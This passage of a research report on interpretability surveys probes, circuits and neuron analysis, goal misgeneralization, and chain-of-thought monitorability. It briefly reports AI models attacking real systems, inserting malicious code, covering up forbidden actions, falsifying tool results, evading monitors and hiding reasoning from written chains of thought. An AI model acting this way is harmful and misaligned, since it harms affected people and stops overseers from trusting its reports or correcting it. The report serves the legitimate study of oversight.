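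They guessed that a planning network would represent its plan square by square, and proposed two concepts. Agent Approach Direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and Box Push Direction is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each concept has five classes: up, down, left, right and never. Both concern the future, so nobody can label a square until the game is over.

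For each class k, the probe computes a score

scoreₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 activations for one square in one layer and wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. The highest score gives the probe's answer. Such a probe has only 160 weights and sees a single square, so it could hardly work out a route by itself. Bush and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

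Plain accuracy would have been misleading because the agent never touches most squares. If 90% of squares belonged to "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues used macro F1 instead. For each class, F1 combines precision P, the share of the probe's answers for that class that are right, with recall R, the share of that class's squares that the probe finds:

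F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five classes. A probe that always predicts "never" would score about 0.95 on that class and 0 on the other four, which averages to 0.19.

By this measure, probes that read the network's activations scored far higher than probes that read the raw board, for both concepts and in all three layers. Adding neighbouring squares to the input helped the raw-board probes considerably but the activation probes very little, so the activations at each square already contained most of the relevant information. The raw-board probes are a weak baseline, however, because one square of the board shows little more than whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The gap in scores shows that the network computes something about each square's future, but not that this affects the agent's moves.

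### A plan forming between moves

Reading both concepts off every square produces a map of arrows, which usually form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues followed these maps from tick to tick. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several could grow at once.

In one level, the first map showed a box going down a short corridor to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor, leaving the agent unable to get behind it and push it the rest of the way. Over the following ticks, the arrows through the corridor disappeared and a longer route replaced them. In another level, the map at first showed two boxes going to the same target. One of those boxes could reach no other target, and by the fifth tick the map showed the other box going to a different one.

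The maps show only that the arrows changed, though Bush and colleagues describe the agent as appearing to "realize" that a route won't work. These examples come from levels designed to make plans easy to see, but a broader measurement also supports the idea that plans improve with time. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' maps matched its later play better as the ticks passed. During training, the two concepts became easier to read at about the time the agent began to benefit from those extra steps.

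### Writing a plan into the network

To test whether the agent acts on these maps, Bush and colleagues edited them. The probe's weights for a class also give a direction in activation space, and adding them to a square's activations pushes the network towards representing that class there:

g′ = g + wₖ

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the "never" weights to squares on the short route, and the weights for one direction to the square where the long route began. The agent had to fill in the rest of the long route itself. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size in the same places.

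| Layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 80.6% success rate for redirecting boxes is stronger evidence than the 98.8% for redirecting the agent, because random vectors also diverted the agent surprisingly often. Their success varied widely. In layer 3, the five sets of random vectors averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Random vectors in layer 3 almost never made the agent push a box the long way round, so the content of the edit clearly mattered there.

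Each figure covers 200 levels, but Bush and colleagues made these by rotating and mirroring 25 designs, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

### From a readable plan to the circuit that builds it

A probe can locate a plan without showing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a separately trained DRC network makes its plans on 10 × 10 boards. They examined its 96 channels by hand. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers across the whole board. Many channels correspond to directions. When a "box right" channel is active on a square, a box that reaches that square will go right. They labelled 59 of the 96 as path channels, which hold the planned routes of boxes or the agent, and could find no pattern in 21.

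To check the labels, they erased what each path channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute its value from the current board. This cut the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share solved by 41.3%.

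The network's weights then showed how routes form. Its kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square, carry out five operations:

1. Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. Plan-extension kernels spread an active path to the next square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
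3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values to the path channels, which stops a path from running through them.
4. The same plan-extension kernels carry negative values back along a path that has hit an obstacle. This erases its last few squares and lets an alternative form.
5. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The fourth operation lets the network discard a bad route, a mechanism missing from the arrow maps. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the fifth operation in a level with two equally good routes. Normally, only one route was still active after a short time. When they removed the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels, both stayed active. The network also has long-term channels that don't take part in this competition between routes. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions,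 these channels store the second box's move until the first box has passed.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels directly and counted how often the agent made the move they had chosen for it. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an earlier probe, a gap within the margins of error. Editing the agent's own path channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the corresponding probe. They attribute the difference to probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The highest score, 99.7%, came from editing channels that pass the next move to the output, so it is weak evidence about planning. These figures aren't comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, who counted whole levels instead of single moves.

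### What the mechanism adds to watching the agent play

This agent tends to take short routes because paths grow only a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects box and target first. The path channels don't record a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Someone who only watched the agent play would probably attribute its short routes to the reward, which deducts 0.1 for every step. "It prefers short routes" and "it takes whichever route connects first" both fit almost all of its ordinary play, and they predict different behavior only in cases that an observer would have little reason to try.

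Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers extend the agent's abilities. The agent's representation of long paths fades on boards much larger than those it trained on, but after the researchers multiplied the plan-extension weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. A decision tree fitted to the agent's moves, like those that VIPER produces, could match its play on ordinary boards but would not suggest this change. The tree also would not contain the corridor route that the network computed and then discarded, because the agent never took that route.

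Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. Their evidence for an internal search is strong, and they found the main mechanisms in four other trained networks. They also liken the path activations to a learned estimate of value. This comparison is looser because, as they acknowledge, the activations don't fall as a route gets longer, although the reward does.

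### Neurons, features and circuits

The Sokoban network was unusually easy to study because each square of the board had its own activations, so researchers knew where to look, and most channels could be interpreted individually. Language models have no board to match their activations to, and researchers disagree about which of their parts to interpret.

The obvious part of a network to interpret is the neuron, a single unit in one of its hidden layers. A neuron in a language model produces one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to a running total that later layers take as input. Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than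 neurons represents each concept with many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

If that is right, researchers have to untangle the activations before they can read them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to do this. It approximates a list of activations x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, each fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the present input, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than neurons, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once. Typically it minimises

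‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + … + |fₘ|)

where x̂ is the approximation and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers choose both m and λ, and different choices give different features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether this process converges on one complete list of basic units. They first moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the approximation, which showed that the smaller autoencoder had missed something. They then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions themselves and found that many features split into parts, such as a feature for Einstein that split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger autoencoder therefore gives finer-grained features, but they aren't the indivisible parts of the network. Autoencoders can even produce readable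 features when trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

A circuit is a set of units and the connections through which they produce a behaviour, such as the path channels and plan-extension kernels in the Sokoban network. The units can be neurons or autoencoder features, so researchers still have to choose which to use.

### The return to neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to them. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training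 data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles seem to have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many poles that look polysemantic started by detecting one thing and came to detect others associated with it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

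In *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that we currently understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, since researchers could correctly label most neurons and still not know how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

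In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because the description "fires on Colorado" would pass even if the neuron also fired on Utah.

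*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, interprets neurons by what they contribute rather than by what makes them fire. For example, one neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. It looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

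Even if every neuron had a clear label, an explanation might list too many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model needs falls as models get larger, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rises from about 14,000 to 286,000.

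That count covers everything the model needs to keep its predictions nearly intact, but controlling a single behavior can take far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject. They also found that descriptions based on neurons were as sparse as those based on autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring features.

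The best unit to analyse also depends on the task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that, in open models, steering behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained probe may therefore be better for monitoring an agent. A team that wants to find out what a model has learned can start with neurons, without first deciding what to label.

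### From one model call to a whole run

The Sokoban agent consists almost entirely of its network. Its memory is the network's own activations, and it interacts only with the board. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, may keep its memory in files, act through tools, and pass work to other agents. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of single components therefore miss much of what people need to know when such a system fails.

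They also argue that an error in reading an image at one step may limit the agent's reasoning two steps later, lead it to choose the wrong tool two steps after that, and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. A correct account of the seventh step can therefore miss the cause. The airline agent's wrong cancellation, for example, came from a mistake in the note it had written four steps earlier.

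Zhu and colleagues also point out that explanations of different components don't combine easily. A map of the pixels that influenced a vision model, the attention weights of a language model (roughly, how much it draws on each earlier token) and a log of tool calls have no common scale, so an investigator can't rank them to find the weakest component. Standard interpretability tools don't show which memories an agent saved, retrieved or ignored, or whether another agent misunderstood a message. If the system serves many users at once, the investigator must first work out which activity belongs to the failed request.

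They conclude that the behaviour of such a system can't be explained by adding up explanations of its components. This is sound as a practical warning but too strong as a claim of principle. Someone who knew what the network computed at every step, and had every message, memory and tool output, would have everything that determined the run. They would still have to connect the pieces and describe them at a useful level of detail, just as someone who knows all the rules of Chen's simulated societies may have to run the simulation to see what happens. The amount of material makes this hard. At 286,000 neurons per token, a run of 100,000 tokens involves about 29 billion neuron activations.

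A sensible approach is to use the execution trace to find the steps that matter and then study the network's internals at those steps. METR could work out why agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face because many of them wrote down their reasons. Investigators may not be able to rely on written reasons for much longer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A transcript from such a model might show an attack without including the model's reasons for it.

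This has changed what interpretability teams work on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move at Google DeepMind from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which researchers can make measurable progress. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team now helps investigate incidents in which Claude models attacked real people's systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led to its decision.

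A method from the same team is meant to recover some of what a transcript omits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. Measuring and changing these representations revealed reasoning and reactions that didn't appear in the model's output. For an agent, the method could show that a concept such as "scorer" was active when the agent chose to attack. It would not show how that concept entered the run, which might depend on a message another agent sent hours earlier.

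Researchers could measure how much access to a model's internals helps investigators who already have the transcript by planting a known cause of the agent's behavior in some runs. They would give one group of investigators only the transcripts and another group the activations as well, then compare how often each group found the cause. Zhu and colleagues propose benchmarks with engineered failures for a similar purpose, and would judge methods by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. Researchers would need to confirm good results on planted causes with real incidents, since RecordRoute did far better on planted errors than on natural ones.

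## Where results, mechanism and the agent's own account disagree

A transcript, recordings of the network's activations and the agent's own explanation may point to different causes of the agent's behavior. Researchers have studied such disagreements in systems simple enough that they could work out which account was right.

### A goal that held until the coin moved

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so they couldn't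 succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

The agents learned to reach the coin competently. Anyone watching them would probably have concluded that they were after the coin, and would have predicted their play well. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places within the agents' reach, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

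Testing the agent on additional ordinary levels would not have revealed the mistake, because in those levels running right and seeking the coin led to the same place. An observer faces the same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, but here it arose in training, where the reward didn't distinguish between the two goals.

Even with the coin moved, the score alone can overstate an agent's interest in coins. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But an agent that runs right will bump into many coins on the way, and a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The paper suggests that the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. The trained agent did not go out of its way for the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

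Small changes in training led agents to learn a different goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level had a similar effect. On a level with the coin at the far end, agents trained with and without these changes would both run right and take the coin, so a viewer would have no reason to describe them differently.

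The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply running right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through that wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The agent's value estimates did not match its behaviour. In these agents, an actor chooses the actions, and a critic estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going.

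Someone who had examined only the critic would have correctly rejected "it wants the coin" but wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. This matters for any method that explains an agent through its value estimates, as HIGHLIGHTS does. Such a method is more reliable when the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. When a separate actor chooses the actions, someone has to check that its choices agree with the estimates.

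A low score in new conditions doesn't by itself show that an agent has the wrong goal, since it may simply have lost the ability to act sensibly. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of a trajectory τ. One treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward R, and the other treats it as a device d, which follows a fixed table of responses:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

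p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the probability of each reward or table before anyone sees the run. If the score is low but p_agent is larger on average, the diagnosis is that the agent has the wrong goal. In a test on a 20 × 20 grid, runs that headed for the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, where a smaller number means a more probable run. For runs that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point, the figures were 72 for the agent and 69 for the device, which slightly favours the device.

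The calculation needs a list of possible goals, and in this test it assumed that an agent's errors are random. It therefore still has the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised about telling goals from errors. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Moving the coin exposed the difference between two goals, but no such test can distinguish two systems that give the same answer to every question they can receive. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock face with 59 hours, where sums wrap around just as 10 + 3 = 1 on an ordinary clock. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and networks that answer all of them correctly can still use different procedures.

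Both of the networks that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely placed the numbers around circles, like the hours on a dial. The number a sits at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. One network then used a procedure known as the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier. It adds the two angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1.

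The other network used what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle. The pairs 10 and 3, 12 and 1, and 5 and 8 all sum to 13. The midpoints of the first two pairs are in the direction of 15°, and the midpoint of the third is at 195°, directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The regions around these lines resemble slices of pizza.

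Unlike adding angles, this procedure can't distinguish between sums when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial, because their midpoint is always the centre, where all the lines cross. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A 59-hour dial has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still have midpoints close to the centre. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be closer together on another.

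For a single circle, the score that each procedure gives to a possible answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The Pizza score also shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the dial.

The networks therefore give the same answers, but the scores behind those answers differ by the extra factor. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also measured how the scores responded to small changes in the position of each number. The Pizza procedure uses only the sum of the two positions, so a small shift in either should have the same effect. The Clock procedure multiplies them, so the effects usually differ. The average similarity between the two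 effects was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the other.

The difference also matters if someone damages or simplifies the networks. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely when the two numbers were certain distances apart. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4%, while the Clock network still answered every question correctly. Neither intact network made any errors, but someone who knew the mechanism could have predicted which sums would fail.

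Which procedure a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the network could use attention, which lets it multiply information from the two numbers. Networks tended to learn the Clock when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Some networks may use both. Many used neither, since only 34% of one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles at all. Finding the Clock in one network therefore doesn't show that another network giving the same answers also uses it.

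Later work questions how different the Clock and the Pizza are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, if a number below 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4, it must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals. In one group from a Pizza network, a neuron that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Each group alone narrows the answer to several candidates, and combining the groups leaves one.

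Both descriptions can be right, because they describe the network at different levels of detail. Predicting which sums will fail when a network loses a circle requires distinguishing Clock from Pizza, but the description that merges them may be more useful for understanding what networks of this kind tend to learn. Talking about "the" mechanism of a network therefore requires specifying which differences matter.

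### What a model writes about its own reasoning

We can ask a language model how it adds, which we can't do with these small networks. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the sum, while another works out its last digit. If the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and adding the tens.

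The answer was right and the model described a valid way to reach it, so nobody could have found the mismatch by checking the arithmetic. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to add by predicting the results of sums, but learned to explain addition from people's descriptions of how they do it. Nothing in that training requires its method and its explanation to agree. In the terms used here, the model's account is behaviourally faithful for this sum but lacks explanatory faithfulness.

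That account came after the answer, whereas reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer and can use what they have written. This makes the text more likely to be part of the computation, but it may still leave out something important. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

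Chen, Benton and colleagues knew what they had changed between the two versions of each question, so when the answer switched, they had evidence that the change mattered without needing to look inside the models. Such a test can show that a model's account omitted an influence, but not whether the rest of the account is accurate.

Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have recently studied what makes a model's written reasoning more or less useful to someone watching for harmful behaviour, a property they call monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two indirect measures: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains, known as controllability. A model will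 reveal some of its working when it needs to write it down, but may reveal much less if it doesn't need to or can shape the text at will.

OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training, which predict text better, are also better at reasoning without writing. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can make a model's written reasoning more controllable. Developers pursue most of these changes to make models more capable, so OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and also cites reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly. Like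 the Sokoban network's ticks, this allows more computation between visible outputs.

The evidence on controllability is less clear. OpenAI had earlier found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning, and that they got worse with more post-training and more time to think. Reinforcement learning is a common part of post-training, so its effect on controllability seems to depend on how developers use it.

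Controllability may also be a poor proxy for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) evaluated 12 models with six of the direct tests of monitorability that Guan, Wang and colleagues had proposed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each test, a monitor read a model's reasoning without its final answer and tried to identify something about the model's behaviour, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it or which theorems it had applied. The relation between controllability and the monitor's success varied with the test and the kind of control requested. OpenAI calls its own two measures imperfect proxies. The finding about unwritten reasoning seems the more worrying of the two, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out the steps may omit them even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

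Developers can also train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought C has high mutual information with its output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H is entropy, so this is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had taught the model to evade a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without this problem.

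This is useful for readers who want to predict results, but less so for those who want to understand the mechanism, because it rewards explanations for predicting the output rather than for describing the computation accurately. If Claude had given its explanation about carrying the one before answering, a reader would have known that the answer would be 95, even though Claude did not compute it that way.

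A model's statements about an act can also be a poor guide to whether it will commit that act. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a July test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replays the model often attacked even where, asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

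### Knowing the mechanism without knowing the result

Even with a complete and accurate account of the hospital robot's network, engineers couldn't say where the robot will be at three o'clock, because that depends on who orders medicine, which doors are shut and how people in the corridors react to it. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum essay from late 2022, bases a general argument on this kind of difficulty.

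The essay starts from computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to let them run. Astronomers, by contrast, can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through each step in between. The essay cites ecologists who argue that many ecosystems are computationally irreducible, because their parts interact in complex ways and can create conditions that nobody could have listed in advance. It then argues that a very capable AI system and its surroundings would probably have the same features, so people would have to run such an agent in a particular environment to learn how it behaves there: "There is no shortcut, such as one based on the agent's internal data."

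If the environment is unknown, we can't even run the agent. The essay recommends coarse models built on sound general principles. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and a political scientist may be able to predict that turnout will rise in a crisis without knowing by how much. Such predictions can hold in new conditions, but they cover only a few aspects of the system.

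The author's best example, from the discussion below the essay, concerns evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but in many animals it produced a drive for sex. Birth control let people satisfy that drive without having children. Biologists can explain this with a simple model based on behaviour, even though they still know little about which genes combine to produce the drive.

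In the comments, Erik replies that people rarely need the detailed predictions that the argument rules out. Nobody can predict each move of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, without running it. But someone who knew that it searches ahead and values winning positions could predict that it will usually win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether an agent is still in a training environment, change the result of that check, and see the agent start to behave badly. They would have learned something important about how it might act after release without predicting any specific action. Erik concedes that this example is unrealistically optimistic, but argues that nothing in the essay makes it impossible.

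Another commenter, Beren, adds that researchers might understand only the parts of an agent that bear on the question, such as those that plan and assign value. Beren also rejects the essay's comparison with the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion effort to simulate the brain that the essay counts as a failure. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a network exactly, change any of them, and repeat an experiment on identical copies, none of which neuroscientists can do with a brain.

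The essay's author agrees in reply that coarse facts would be valuable but doubts that researchers can extract them from internals quickly enough. A sign of deception that works in every environment the researchers have tried might fail in one they haven't. Another commenter objects that the author is asking for a guarantee, which hardly any science can provide. Predictions in chemistry often hold in new conditions while those in ecology often don't, and it is hard to know in advance which field the study of networks will resemble.

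The Sokoban network is evidence against the stronger form of the essay's claim. Taufeeque and colleagues learned from the weights how the network extends its paths, and used this to make it work on a board much larger than any in its training. They had successfully predicted its behavior in new conditions from fine internal detail. But the network was small and its surroundings were fully known, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would work for a language-model agent on the open internet.

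Coarse models also carry risks. In CoinRun, "an agent trained to get coins will go for coins" was a simple prediction from a plausible general principle, and it failed as soon as the coin moved. The essay requires the principles to be roughly correct, but often people can find out whether they are only by testing them or looking inside the system. The critic's value estimates did not depend on the coin, which was a warning that the obvious description of the agent might be wrong, even though the critic was a bad guide to what the agent would do instead.

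Researchers can show that an agent might behave differently outside tests by finding one internal mechanism that detects tests and affects its actions. Showing that it won't takes much more work, because they have to account for every such mechanism. Suppose the hospital's engineers establish that the robot's network receives no signal from a clock. They can then rule out any behaviour that depends on reading the time, however complicated the hospital is, but the robot might still behave differently at night because its camera may register the dark. Engineers can rule out a whole class of behaviour without predicting each act, but only if their account of the relevant part of the system has no gaps.

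The argument also allows for explanations made in hindsight. The ecologists quoted in the essay say that people can often explain what a complex system did even when they could not have predicted it. An engineer with the robot's logs and activations may be able to show exactly why it arrived late on Tuesday without being able to predict when it will be late again. Such an explanation can be accurate and useful for a repair even if it fails a test of prediction.

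### Learning about a model by talking to it

Most people will never trace a circuit, and a conversation with the model may be their only practical way to understand it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes making better use of that conversation. In agentic interpretability, a language model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. Over several turns, it infers what the person knows and where they are confused, and adapts its explanations. Despite its name, the proposal is mostly about explainability as this report uses the word, because it aims to give people a better picture of what the model does.

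One of their imagined examples is a chess tutor. Earlier research had taught grandmasters new concepts extracted from AlphaZero. A language-model version could adapt to the player, which a fixed explanation can't do. It could discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, introduce one unfamiliar idea, and set puzzles to check whether the player has grasped it. The same approach could help a nurse who wants to know when the hospital robot will be late and doesn't need a list of its path channels.

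A model that teaches people about itself may be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this under the heading "Models do not know why they behave as they do". A model may fail on long documents, for instance, without detecting this. They suggest that the person and the model investigate together, with the person posing hypothetical cases and both comparing the model's responses. This is sensible because it shifts attention from the model's theories about itself to its behaviour, which people can check. With an agent, they would have to check full runs, since what it says it would do may differ from what it does.

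A model that adapts to its listener may become more convincing without becoming more accurate. For example, someone who learned long addition at school would readily accept a model's claim that it carried the one. A deceptive model could use what it has learned about the listener to mislead them more effectively. Kim and colleagues concede that conversation may miss important behaviour in deceptive models, and they prefer direct inspection for safety-critical uses. They defend the conversational approach partly by arguing that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception in 2025. That defence is weaker now that METR has found agents falsifying tool results.

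To measure whether a conversation has helped, Kim and colleagues propose testing whether people can predict the model's behaviour on new examples. After the conversation, the person guesses some property of new input-output pairs, such as whether the model would rate the output highly, and researchers compare the guesses with the model's own ratings. A comparison group would need to spend the same length of time seeing examples of the model's behaviour without any explanation, since people might learn only from the examples and not from the model's commentary.

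Conversations are hard to study in a controlled way because each person's replies change what the model says next. Kim and colleagues suggest that other language models could stand in for people during development. This would be cheaper, but a language model may follow an explanation that would confuse a human reader, or share the teacher's mistaken beliefs about how models work. Researchers would still need to test explanations with people to show that people understand them.

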